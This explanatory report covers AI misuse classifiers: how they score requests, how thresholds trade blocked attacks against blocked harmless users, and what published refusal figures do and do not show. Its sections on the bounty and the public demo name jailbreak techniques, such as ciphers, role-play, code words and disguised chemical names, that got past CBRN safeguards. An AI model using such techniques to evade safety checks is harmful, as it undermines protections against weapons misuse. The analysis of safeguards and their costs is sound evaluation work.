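# How much harmless use AI misuse classifiers block: production-traffic figures and what they imply

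## What misuse classifiers do and what happens when they fire

A misuse classifier is a program that runs beside an AI model and scores users' requests and the model's answers. When a score suggests prohibited content, the classifier can stop the exchange. The prohibited content is mostly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, help with cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about how its classifiers work and how much they block. Other developers run similar systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for models that the company treats as highly capable in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that earlier OpenAI systems ran a topic filter first, then ran a classifier that needed more compute only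 on what the filter picked out.

Classifiers sometimes mistakenly flag ordinary questions about chemistry homework, lab results or buggy code. Developers accept these mistakes because a model that relies on its training alone to refuse harmful requests is fairly easy to get around.

### Why refusal training is not enough

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, gives very long prompts and odd capitalization as examples. In the research paper of the same name, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded those that failed even against a model with no safety training. On held-out prompts, which used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone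 refused 14 percent. With classifiers added, the system refused over 95 percent.

In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that refusal training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from text to code. Another reason to use a separate classifier is that a developer can retrain it when someone finds a new attack, without changing the main model.

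Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most prohibited questions in a field. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the first deployment of these classifiers on Claude Opus 4, attributes most of the CBRN risk to long processes in which a person needs help repeatedly. The report gives the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of a single fact that the safeguards aren't meant to hide, though they often block it anyway. A universal jailbreak is especially dangerous because it gives a novice, who can't check the model's answers, the detailed help they need with many different steps.

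Sharma and colleagues use a toy calculation to explain why a safeguard can leak some answers and still be worth having. In it, a process has 50 steps, and a novice completes each one with 95 percent probability given a fully detailed answer, or 50 percent given an answer with half the detail. With full detail throughout, the novice has about an 8 percent chance of finishing (0.95 to the power of 50). If safeguards leave full detail on 60 percent of steps and half detail on the rest, the average chance per step falls to 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million (0.77 to the power of 50). The exact size of that drop means little, because the calculation treats steps as independent and a real novice could ask follow-up questions and recover from errors.

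Guarded models can still be jailbroken, though some take much more effort than others. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model remained vulnerable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

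### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks Claude how to store pool chlorine safely. In the design that Sharma and colleagues describe, an input classifier reads the prompt first. The classifier is a language model, usually a smaller one, that the developer has fine-tuned only to judge whether a conversation is an attempt to get restricted information. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on recent models cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results and files. Text that the user never typed can set one off.

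If the input score stays under a set level, the model starts to write, and an output classifier scores the answer as it appears. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested how often this partial text is harmful, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. They cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of the attempts, the fragment already contained harmful information.

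The input classifier blocks most of the attacks that the model's refusal training misses. On a sample of prompts from people paid to break an earlier version of the system, 14 percent of attacks succeeded when the model had only its refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent.

The output classifier in this design scores the answer without the prompt, so attackers can disguise a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of asking the model to call its chemicals "food flavorings", which makes the answer look like cookery. Cunningham and colleagues fixed much of this weakness with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does, and then scores the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it, so it has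 both the code words and their meaning. Their ordinary input classifier worked in this role, so they needed no new training method.

Attackers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at a bit under half the earlier rate, 2 in 226,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. The comparison is rough because it relies on only two vulnerabilities in the newer system. The exchange classifier needed about 50 percent more computation than the older pair of classifiers.

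### How written rules become a classifier

A classifier needs examples to learn from, and real requests for weapons help are rare and hard to collect. To get around this, Anthropic starts with a set of written rules for what a classifier should block and allow, which it calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. Its restricted categories include scaling up production of chemicals on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its permitted categories include explaining the properties of common household chemicals, which covers the question about pool chlorine.

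A language model without refusal training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless queries from contractors. They then fine-tune the classifier on all of this data. To change what the classifier blocks, they can edit the rules and run the process again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a revision, in which outside experts commented on the new rules.

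The permitted half of the constitution matters for security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without examples from it were much less resistant to jailbreaks. They suggest that these classifiers probably give harmless chemistry questions high scores, so developers have to set a laxer threshold to limit false alarms.

Two features of the published rules complicate the word "harmless". The rules permit requests about crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier was built for one purpose and other safeguards cover the rest. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, since a code could hide an answer from the output classifier. Their published instructions apply this to any cipher, whatever its content. Blocking a child's secret-code game would therefore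 count as correct, although the parent who typed it in would consider it a mistake.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A classifier scores each request or answer and flags it if the score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A flagged item is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. The true-positive rate is the share of all harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, neither can be calculated from the other.

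Ten invented requests show how they change together. Each request has a score from 0 to 1, and three of the ten are attacks, a far higher proportion than any real service would have.

| Invented request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a mustard dressing | No | 0.02 |
| Homework on acids and bases | No | 0.05 |
| How soap removes grease | No | 0.08 |
| Which cleaning products to keep apart | No | 0.20 |
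| Essay on gas attacks in the First World War | No | 0.35 |
| Weapons question dressed up as fiction | Yes | 0.50 |
| Doctor's question about treating nerve-agent exposure | No | 0.65 |
| Weapons question hidden in a long document | Yes | 0.75 |
| Chemist's question about pesticide toxicity | No | 0.80 |
| Open request for help producing a restricted chemical | Yes | 0.97 |

Four possible thresholds give these results:

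| Threshold | Requests flagged | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.40 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.30 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the classifier blocks no honest questions but misses two attacks. Catching the attack disguised as fiction requires a threshold below 0.50, which also blocks the doctor's and the chemist's questions. The lower threshold affects the people whose work is closest to the prohibited subject, but not the cook or the student.

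A developer might lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, even though this blocks the history essay and catches no more of the current attacks, because a future attack might score 0.33. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Blocking fewer honest users without letting more attacks through requires more accurate scores, so that the chemist gets 0.30 instead of 0.80.

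Developers often decide first what false-positive rate they will tolerate, then look for the settings that catch the most attacks within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Another allowed at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of test prompts for measuring excessive refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. A low false-positive rate is therefore partly the developer's choice, and it is weak evidence of a classifier's quality unless one also knows how many attacks the classifier catches at the same threshold.

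### What the user gets after a flag

If the input classifier fires, the user may get a refusal instead of an answer. If the flag comes later, the answer stops partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, says that their programs receive such a stop as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". A company that monitors only error messages won't notice that its customers are losing answers. The developer also has to remove or reword the flagged turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing unchanged leads to more refusals. When the model itself declines, its refusal arrives as ordinary text. Counting the two kinds together would attribute the model's own refusals to the classifier.

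The third possibility is a fallback, in which the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If the user has switched this feature off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. Fallbacks became the usual response to a flag on Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic described them as far better for users than an outright refusal. How much better depends on the request, since a fallback makes little difference when both models can answer well but doesn't help a researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities. Some flagged requests are blocked outright instead, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

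A user whose request is blocked may get anything from a slightly weaker answer to no answer at all, and the published percentages are used to represent that whole range. Some of them are very small, such as the 0.38 percentage points of added refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for one system. To judge whether a classifier protects against catastrophic misuse with little loss to harmless users, we also need to know how much help those users actually lose and how much protection the same classifier gives at the same threshold.

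## What a false-positive figure on production traffic counts

Production traffic is the requests that real users send to a deployed model. Developers use three different quantities to describe how much of it their classifiers block, and they often call all three a "refusal rate" or "false-positive rate".

### Added refusals, flag rate and false-positive rate

The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags for blocking, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Added refusals are the refusal rate with the classifier minus the rate without it, in percentage points, so they exclude requests the model would have refused on its own.

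The rate at which classifiers flag queries, the refusals they add, and the guarded system's total refusal rate can all differ. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, and the model refused 3.6 percent on its own. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4 percent that the model had answered, so the guarded system refused 7 percent in total. The classifiers' flag rate was between 3.4 and 7 percent, depending on how many of the model's own refusals they would also have flagged.

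Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as "the proportion of queries refused" and use the other two terms for the same number. They compare their flag rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier figure of 0.38 percent, which measured added refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. If only the classifier changes, a system's flag rate can't be lower than its rate of added refusals, so comparing the two is slightly unfair to the newer system. However, the newer figure is per query and the earlier one is per conversation, which favors the newer system.

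A false-positive figure also depends on whether fallbacks count as refusals. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. It reports on a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) that had three possible outcomes, one of which was referral to a human reviewer. Depending on how referrals were counted, a single run had a false-positive rate of either 11.70 or 1.51 percent and caught either 94.77 or 0.80 percent of attacks. A fallback is also a third outcome, so a developer who counts it as an answer will report far fewer blocks than one who counts it as a refusal.

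### Twenty attacks in a million requests

Production requests aren't labeled as harmful or harmless, so a developer can count flags automatically but has to judge each flagged request to find the mistakes. The flag rate is therefore the easiest figure to publish, but it also includes the attacks that the classifier correctly stopped.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and its classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. It then flags 19 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Its overall flag rate is 0.0519 percent, barely above its false-positive rate. About 96 percent of the flags are false alarms, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by roughly 50,000 to one. Someone who saw only the 95 percent and 0.05 percent figures could easily think that most flags were correct.

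The general relation is

flag rate = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *p*

where *b* is the harmful share of traffic, *t* the true-positive rate and *p* the false-positive rate. The flag rate is an average of *t* and *p*, weighted by how common each kind of request is. Any useful classifier flags harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so *p* must be below the flag rate. The number of harmless requests blocked, as a share of all traffic, can't exceed the flag rate either, since those blocks are among the flags.

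The real figure falls below the limit by an amount that depends on *b*, which nobody observes directly. Suppose a service sees 500 flags in a million requests. If 20 requests were harmful and the classifier caught 19, then 481 flags were mistakes. If someone was running automated jailbreak attempts that week, perhaps 400 requests were harmful and the classifier caught 380. The developer would still count 500 flags, but only 120 would be mistakes, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.012 percent.

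Not knowing how many blocked requests were harmful matters little when a classifier blocks a lot of traffic. The 2024 prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, and nearly all of that must have been harmless unless a large share of Claude's users were seeking weapons. A classifier that blocks 0.05 percent of traffic refuses only 500 requests per million, so a few hundred attacks per million could make up much of what it blocks.

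### Three ways to measure, and who goes missing

The simplest method is to run the classifier over past conversations. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random sample from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users. To measure added refusals, the developer can score the same conversations with and without the classifier. But a sample like theirs doesn't cover companies that reach the model through their own software. It also has to be large if blocks are rare. At a rate of 0.05 percent, 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags, too few to tell what kind of user gets blocked.

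A developer can also label a sample of its traffic. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model labeled each session as purely defensive or not, and Anthropic compared how much of the defensive work different classifiers blocked. This comes much closer to a real false-positive rate than a count of flags does, but it depends on those labels being accurate and assumes that people who used the older models ask the same things as people who choose a stronger one. The sample also leaves out anyone the older models' safeguards had already driven away.

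Shadow deployment avoids the small sample by running the classifier on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them, as Cunningham and colleagues did in December 2025. But because no one is blocked, the results don't show how users would react to a block. Suppose the classifier flags someone's third message. In a shadow deployment, the conversation continues with the flagged text still in it, and the classifier may flag the fourth and fifth messages for the same reason. With real blocking, the user might have reworded the third message and had no more trouble, or might have sent it six more times. The shadow figure could therefore be too high or too low.

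Attackers don't react to a classifier in shadow mode either. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic statement about replacing some invisible safeguards on Fable 5 with visible ones. Anthropic expected the change to cause more false positives, because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust. A classifier also becomes visible when it moves from shadow to live deployment. If the developer then lowers the threshold to deal with new attacks, the false-positive figure measured in shadow mode no longer describes the system people are using.

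Counting blocks after launch captures these reactions but doesn't separate them from the classifier's errors. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to edit their message and retry if the weaker model has also blocked it. A researcher who gets through on the fourth attempt adds three blocks to the count, while one who gives up after the first attempt adds only one, despite having lost more.

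Users who leave can make a classifier look better than it is. A service might get a million requests a week and flag 500 of them, including ten from each of 40 researchers. If 30 of those researchers stop using the service, the next week's flags drop to about 200. The flag rate falls from 0.05 to 0.02 percent even though the classifier hasn't changed. None of the three methods counts people who never tried, such as biologists who read on the help page that Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

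It isn't always clear which method produced a number. In their main text, Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 0.05 percent to a month of shadow deployment, but in an appendix caption they attribute the production refusal rates of all four systems, including this one, to the first week after deployment. If that means live blocking, the figure includes some retries but few of the users who would eventually give up.

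### Why a threshold set on public data gives another rate in production

The refusal rate a developer sets on public data may not hold on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, but in production the pair refused 0.073 percent and the exchange classifier 0.038 percent. The pair's rate was almost twice the exchange classifier's, so a developer can't predict the production rate by applying a fixed correction to the WildChat figure.

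The users are different, and Claude's may ask for different things than the ChatGPT users in WildChat did. Even two Claude models can attract different users, and the two systems compared here guarded different models.

The length of exchanges probably affects the false-positive rate as well. When Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai to estimate computing costs, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. A long input is more likely to contain a passage that looks suspicious out of context, and an output classifier that scores every token has more chances to cross its threshold in a long answer. A public test set with shorter exchanges would miss some of this effect.

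The test prompts in OR-Bench are even further from ordinary use, which is presumably why Sharma and colleagues set a looser limit there than on WildChat. Both limits were maximums, so the 5 percentage points allowed on OR-Bench are not a forecast for production.

Unlike production traffic, public test sets also stay fixed. In a disease outbreak, users would ask many more questions about viruses within days, and a biology classifier's flag rate could rise without any change in the classifier or its threshold.

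### Messages, sessions and users

A rate per message sounds much smaller than the same rate per user. If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with probability *f*, and its errors are independent of one another, a user who sends *n* messages meets at least one block with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The term (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that all *n* messages get through. For *f* = 0.05 percent, the formula gives:

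| Messages sent | Chance of at least one block |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

Someone who sends 20 messages a week sends about 1,000 in a year. If one message in 2,000 is affected, about two in five such users would be affected at least once in that year.

The same formula connects messages with sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. A rate of 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.05 percent of messages if every session had 100 messages, or about 0.26 percent if every session had 20. A classifier that flags 5 percent of sessions could therefore be as strict as one that flags 0.05 percent of messages, but one can't tell without knowing how long the sessions are. Coding agents complicate the comparison because an agent may call the model hundreds of times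 to carry out a single instruction.

Real errors aren't independent, because people keep asking about the same subject. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages, and the classifier wrongly blocks 50 of the 100,000. If those errors fell at random, about 49 users would have at least one message blocked. If they all fell on five toxicologists, 10 messages each, only 0.5 percent of users would be affected, but those five would have a tenth of their messages blocked. As long as everyone sends the same number of messages, concentrating the errors always makes the formula overstate how many users are affected and understate how often the classifier blocks them.

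One block can also lead to others, because a flagged request that stays in the conversation may trigger the classifier again, and so may a document each time the user opens it. A single flag can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so thirty later messages may get weaker answers while the count shows one fallback.

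OpenAI's safeguards can extend the effect of a flag beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to a model once signals of suspicious activity reach certain thresholds. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post about OpenAI's coding tool, describes a stage at which, after repeated flags, OpenAI reroutes all of an account's requests to a less capable model. A programmer at that stage loses the stronger model even for work that no classifier would flag, and a per-message false-positive rate doesn't count that loss.

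### Blocks that follow the rule and still stop a harmless person

So far we have assumed that we know which requests are harmless. Anthropic describes false positives in biology as cases where classifiers fire on "out-of-scope content", and its system card for Fable 5.1 describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under both definitions, a block is a false positive when the written rule doesn't cover the request, but most readers would probably call it one whenever the person asking had no bad intentions.

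A virologist working on a live vaccine might ask Fable 5 which cells are best for growing the weakened virus. The question is routine, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. But Anthropic treats virology as dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and Fable 5 passes such requests to Opus 5. If the classifier flags the question, it is working as its developers trained it to. The table shows how this block and three others would count.

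| Blocked request | In the flag rate? | In added refusals? | False positive under the rule? | Harmless person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons question that the model would have answered | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons question that the model would have refused | Yes | No | No | No |
| Student's homework on acids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virologist's vaccine question | Yes | Yes, if a fallback counts | No | Yes |

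The false-positive rate under the rule would be the same whether this happened to one virologist or to ten thousand. Anthropic's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but also warns professional biologists against using the model. These statements can both be true if blocking professional biology is correct by definition. Labeling traffic doesn't solve this problem when the grader applies the developer's policy, because the grader will mark the virologist's block as correct.

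It is harder to say whether the block is a mistake as a matter of policy. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a weapons developer might send the virologist's exact words, no classifier that uses only the text can tell the two apart, and blocking both may be the right policy. The virologist still goes without an answer, so any measure of how much help a safeguard takes away has to include that block, even if it is justified.

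Whether a question is harmless depends on who asks it as well as on its text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a verification program. Once Anthropic has approved the virologist, Mythos might fully answer the same question that Fable sent to a weaker model.

Cybersecurity has similar cases. Fable 5.1 blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers use this technique more often than defenders do, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for it. Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked.

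That change shows how easily the two kinds of error are confused. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives from Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards and attributes this partly to allowing the search for vulnerabilities. It also describes the improvement as around 60 percent fewer interventions per session. But if the old rule prohibited these searches, blocking them was not a false positive in the "out-of-scope" sense, so allowing them can't have removed any. It did spare harmless programmers a lot of fallbacks, which is arguably more useful. Conversely, a developer who prohibited all chemistry questions would have no false positives on them, even though no chemist could use the model.

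## The first published figures: from 44 percent of traffic to 0.38 percent

The first published figures date from January 2025, when Sharma and colleagues reported three numbers for how much Claude.ai traffic their classifiers blocked: 44 percent, about 1.74 percent and 0.38 percentage points. Each number is for a different system, and each system faced a different kind of attack.

| System | Prohibited field | Production traffic blocked | Test against attacks |
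|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% refused | About 183 active red-teamers, roughly 4,720 hours |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% false positives | A sample of the prompts people had written against the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points of added refusals | Automatically generated jailbreak prompts |

### The prototype and the bounty

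Anthropic designed the prototype to be hard to break and accepted the false alarms that resulted. Its two classifiers were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Sharma and colleagues themselves call the prototype's refusal rate impractically high.

To test the prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes paid hunts for security flaws. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 participants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. All participants got the same ten CBRN questions and a description of how the system worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

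Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs, since nobody had timed them. They divided the logs into blocks of equal length and counted every block in which someone sent a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is a cautious figure. The estimate averages about 26 hours per active participant. The true figure could be lower if people exaggerated in the survey.

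A language model graded the answers against a list of key details taken from answers to the same question by a model without refusal training. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the average unrestricted answer. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once, which is help a real novice wouldn't get.

Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None answered all ten questions at half detail. One had seemed to, but a software error had been letting through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier fired.

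Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on how detailed an answer must be to count. If half the detail of an unrestricted answer is enough, nine reports contained answers to at least seven of the ten questions, which is most of them. If an answer must be as detailed as an unrestricted one, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The abstract claims only that nobody found a universal jailbreak by this stricter standard, and the results support that.

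The grading probably made the attackers look more successful than they were. One participant replaced a question about extracting the toxin ricin with one about extracting protein from bean mash. The answer described ordinary protein extraction but earned 8 points out of 12, compared with 10 for an unrestricted answer to the real question. On the other hand, half the detail was enough for a payout, so participants had little reason to improve an attack once it reached that level.

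The choice of questions also mattered a lot. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest. Meeting the requirement to answer all ten therefore depended heavily on the hardest one or two, so a different list might have produced a different result.

The bounty is still good evidence that classifiers can resist skilled attackers for a long time, at least when the developer tolerates a 44 percent refusal rate. The prototype refused whatever its classifiers scored as suspicious, which included nearly half of ordinary traffic, so an attack had to look more innocent than much of what Claude's regular users typed. A system that refused 44 percent of requests at random would have been easy to beat by sending the same request again.

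### The improved version for the same weapons

Sharma and colleagues then trained new classifiers for the same CBRN field, starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and using the improved training method they later applied to chemical weapons. The new classifiers' false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent, roughly a twenty-fifth of the share the prototype had refused.

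They tested this version on a random tenth of the bounty prompts. The prototype had let 0.5 percent of these attacks through, and the new version let through fewer.

That is encouraging, but the prompts came from people who had spent weeks studying the prototype and had reworded their requests to get around what it blocked. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not be fully representative, because nobody had attacked the new version directly.

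The sample was also an easy test. Even a model with no refusal training and no classifiers gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent of the prompts, so most of them could not have exposed a weakness in any classifier. The rate was probably this low because the participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the prototype.

The developers removed most of the false alarms without any visible loss against old attacks. We don't know how long the new version would have withstood a bounty of its own. It would have been easier to attack in one respect, because attackers would only have needed to look less suspicious than the most suspicious 2 percent or so of ordinary traffic, rather than the most suspicious 44 percent as with the prototype.

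### The chemical-weapons version

The 0.38 percent figure comes from a narrower system, which guarded the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues had also written a much longer list of permitted topics, generated more training data and added more ways of rewording the examples.

The researchers chose classifier thresholds that added at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and that kept the false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries at or below 5 percent. At those thresholds, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations.

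The production figure is fairly close to the tightest of the three limits. This is unsurprising, since choosing the system that catches the most jailbreaks tends to use up the false positives allowed. Cunningham and colleagues later limited a system of this type to 0.1 percent of WildChat. It refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, even though it covered all CBRN weapons.

The later result also makes it hard to say why the figure fell from 1.74 to 0.38 percent. The narrower field could account for all of it, since four classifiers that each added 0.38 points, one for each kind of CBRN weapon, would together add at most 1.52 points, close to 1.74. But the 0.073 percent figure shows that a system can cover the whole field and still block very little, so the thresholds may have mattered more. The field, the rules, the training data and the thresholds all changed as the figure fell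 from 44 to 0.38 percent, so the drop can't be read as a hundredfold gain in accuracy.

For the paper, Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with attacks assembled automatically from known jailbreak techniques, tricks their own red-teamers had found, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent, or 4.4 percent according to Anthropic's plain-language account.

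This test was harder on the classifiers than the bounty in one way. An answer counted as harmful if it covered about a quarter of the topics in a typical unrestricted answer, with a minimum of two, while the bounty had required half. But the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a person who gets blocked will try something else.

The 4.4 percent is also an average over single prompts, so it is a poor guide to universal jailbreaks. The same average could mean that every attack technique works 4.4 percent of the time, which would be little use to someone who needs help with dozens of steps, or that about one technique in 23 works every time, which would break the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues checked for this and found that no single text transformation they tried got answers to all ten questions, though an attacker might invent one that does.

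### The 23.7 percent overhead

Sharma and colleagues also estimated that the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers would add 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude. They priced every token in an average production exchange at Anthropic's customer prices and compared the classifiers' cost with the main model's.

Nearly all of the extra compute goes to processing prompts. The average prompt was about 32 times as long as the average answer, and each classifier processes only its own side of the exchange, so about 97 percent of the text they process is prompt. The 23.7 percent increase is essentially the compute a smaller model uses to process everything a second time. In the prototype, that second model was as large as the main one, so total compute must have been much closer to double.

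This estimate uses list prices and assumes an efficient setup in which the classifiers' standing instructions are already stored. Actual computing costs could be higher or lower.

Sharma and colleagues presented 0.38 points and 23.7 percent as acceptable to a developer. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that the same two figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Neither group based its judgment on a measurement of what users or the company lost.

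### Thousands of hours and 0.38 percent

Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused 44 percent of traffic and found no universal jailbreak. The system that added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals was a different one, and it had faced only automated prompts. The paper therefore doesn't show that a system can withstand human red-teaming while adding so few refusals.

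Sharma and colleagues disclose in their abstract that the human testing was done on an "early" system and that the low refusal rate came from "enhanced" classifiers. Anthropic's announcement also distinguished a prototype from an updated version, but added that the updated version had "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations". That is weak evidence that the two are similarly robust, since the prototype's reputation came from tests against people. Only the 1.74 percent version links the two systems, and the evidence for that link comes from attacks written for the prototype.

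Later accounts blurred the distinction. VentureBeat described the prototype and then reported that the researchers had tested "these" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting jailbreak success from 86 to 4.4 percent. A reader would naturally credit the prototype with that result. When Anthropic announced the next generation of classifiers, it listed the 4.4 percent success rate, the 23.7 percent overhead, the 0.38 percent increase in refusals and a bug bounty as facts about a single "first generation".

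Anthropic also wrote in that announcement that participants in the bounty found one universal jailbreak. Participants in the paper's bounty found none, so Anthropic was presumably referring to a public demo that it ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. In the demo, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got it to answer at least one, and Anthropic estimates that they spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying.

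Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

The demo is the closest thing to a human test of the chemical-weapons version, and attackers beat it in less total time than the bounty participants had spent on the prototype. The format partly explains this. Participants learned almost immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The demo also had far more participants than the bounty.

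The 0.38-point increase in refusals also can't be attributed to the demo system that was broken after 3,700 hours, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the demo's classifiers. It describes them only as its new technique applied to chemical weapons. They may have been the same classifiers at the same thresholds, or they may have been stricter.

### Nineteen conversations

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, so the rate is imprecise. Another random sample of 5,000 could easily have contained 14 or 25.

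The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For rare events, the Wilson formula works better than the simplest one. With *p* = 0.0038, *n* = 5,000 and *z* = 1.96, it gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which comes to roughly 0.24 to 0.59 percent. In a million conversations, the classifiers would block somewhere between 2,400 and 5,900 that the model would have answered. The top of the range is about two and a half times the bottom, so the second decimal place in "0.38" means very little.

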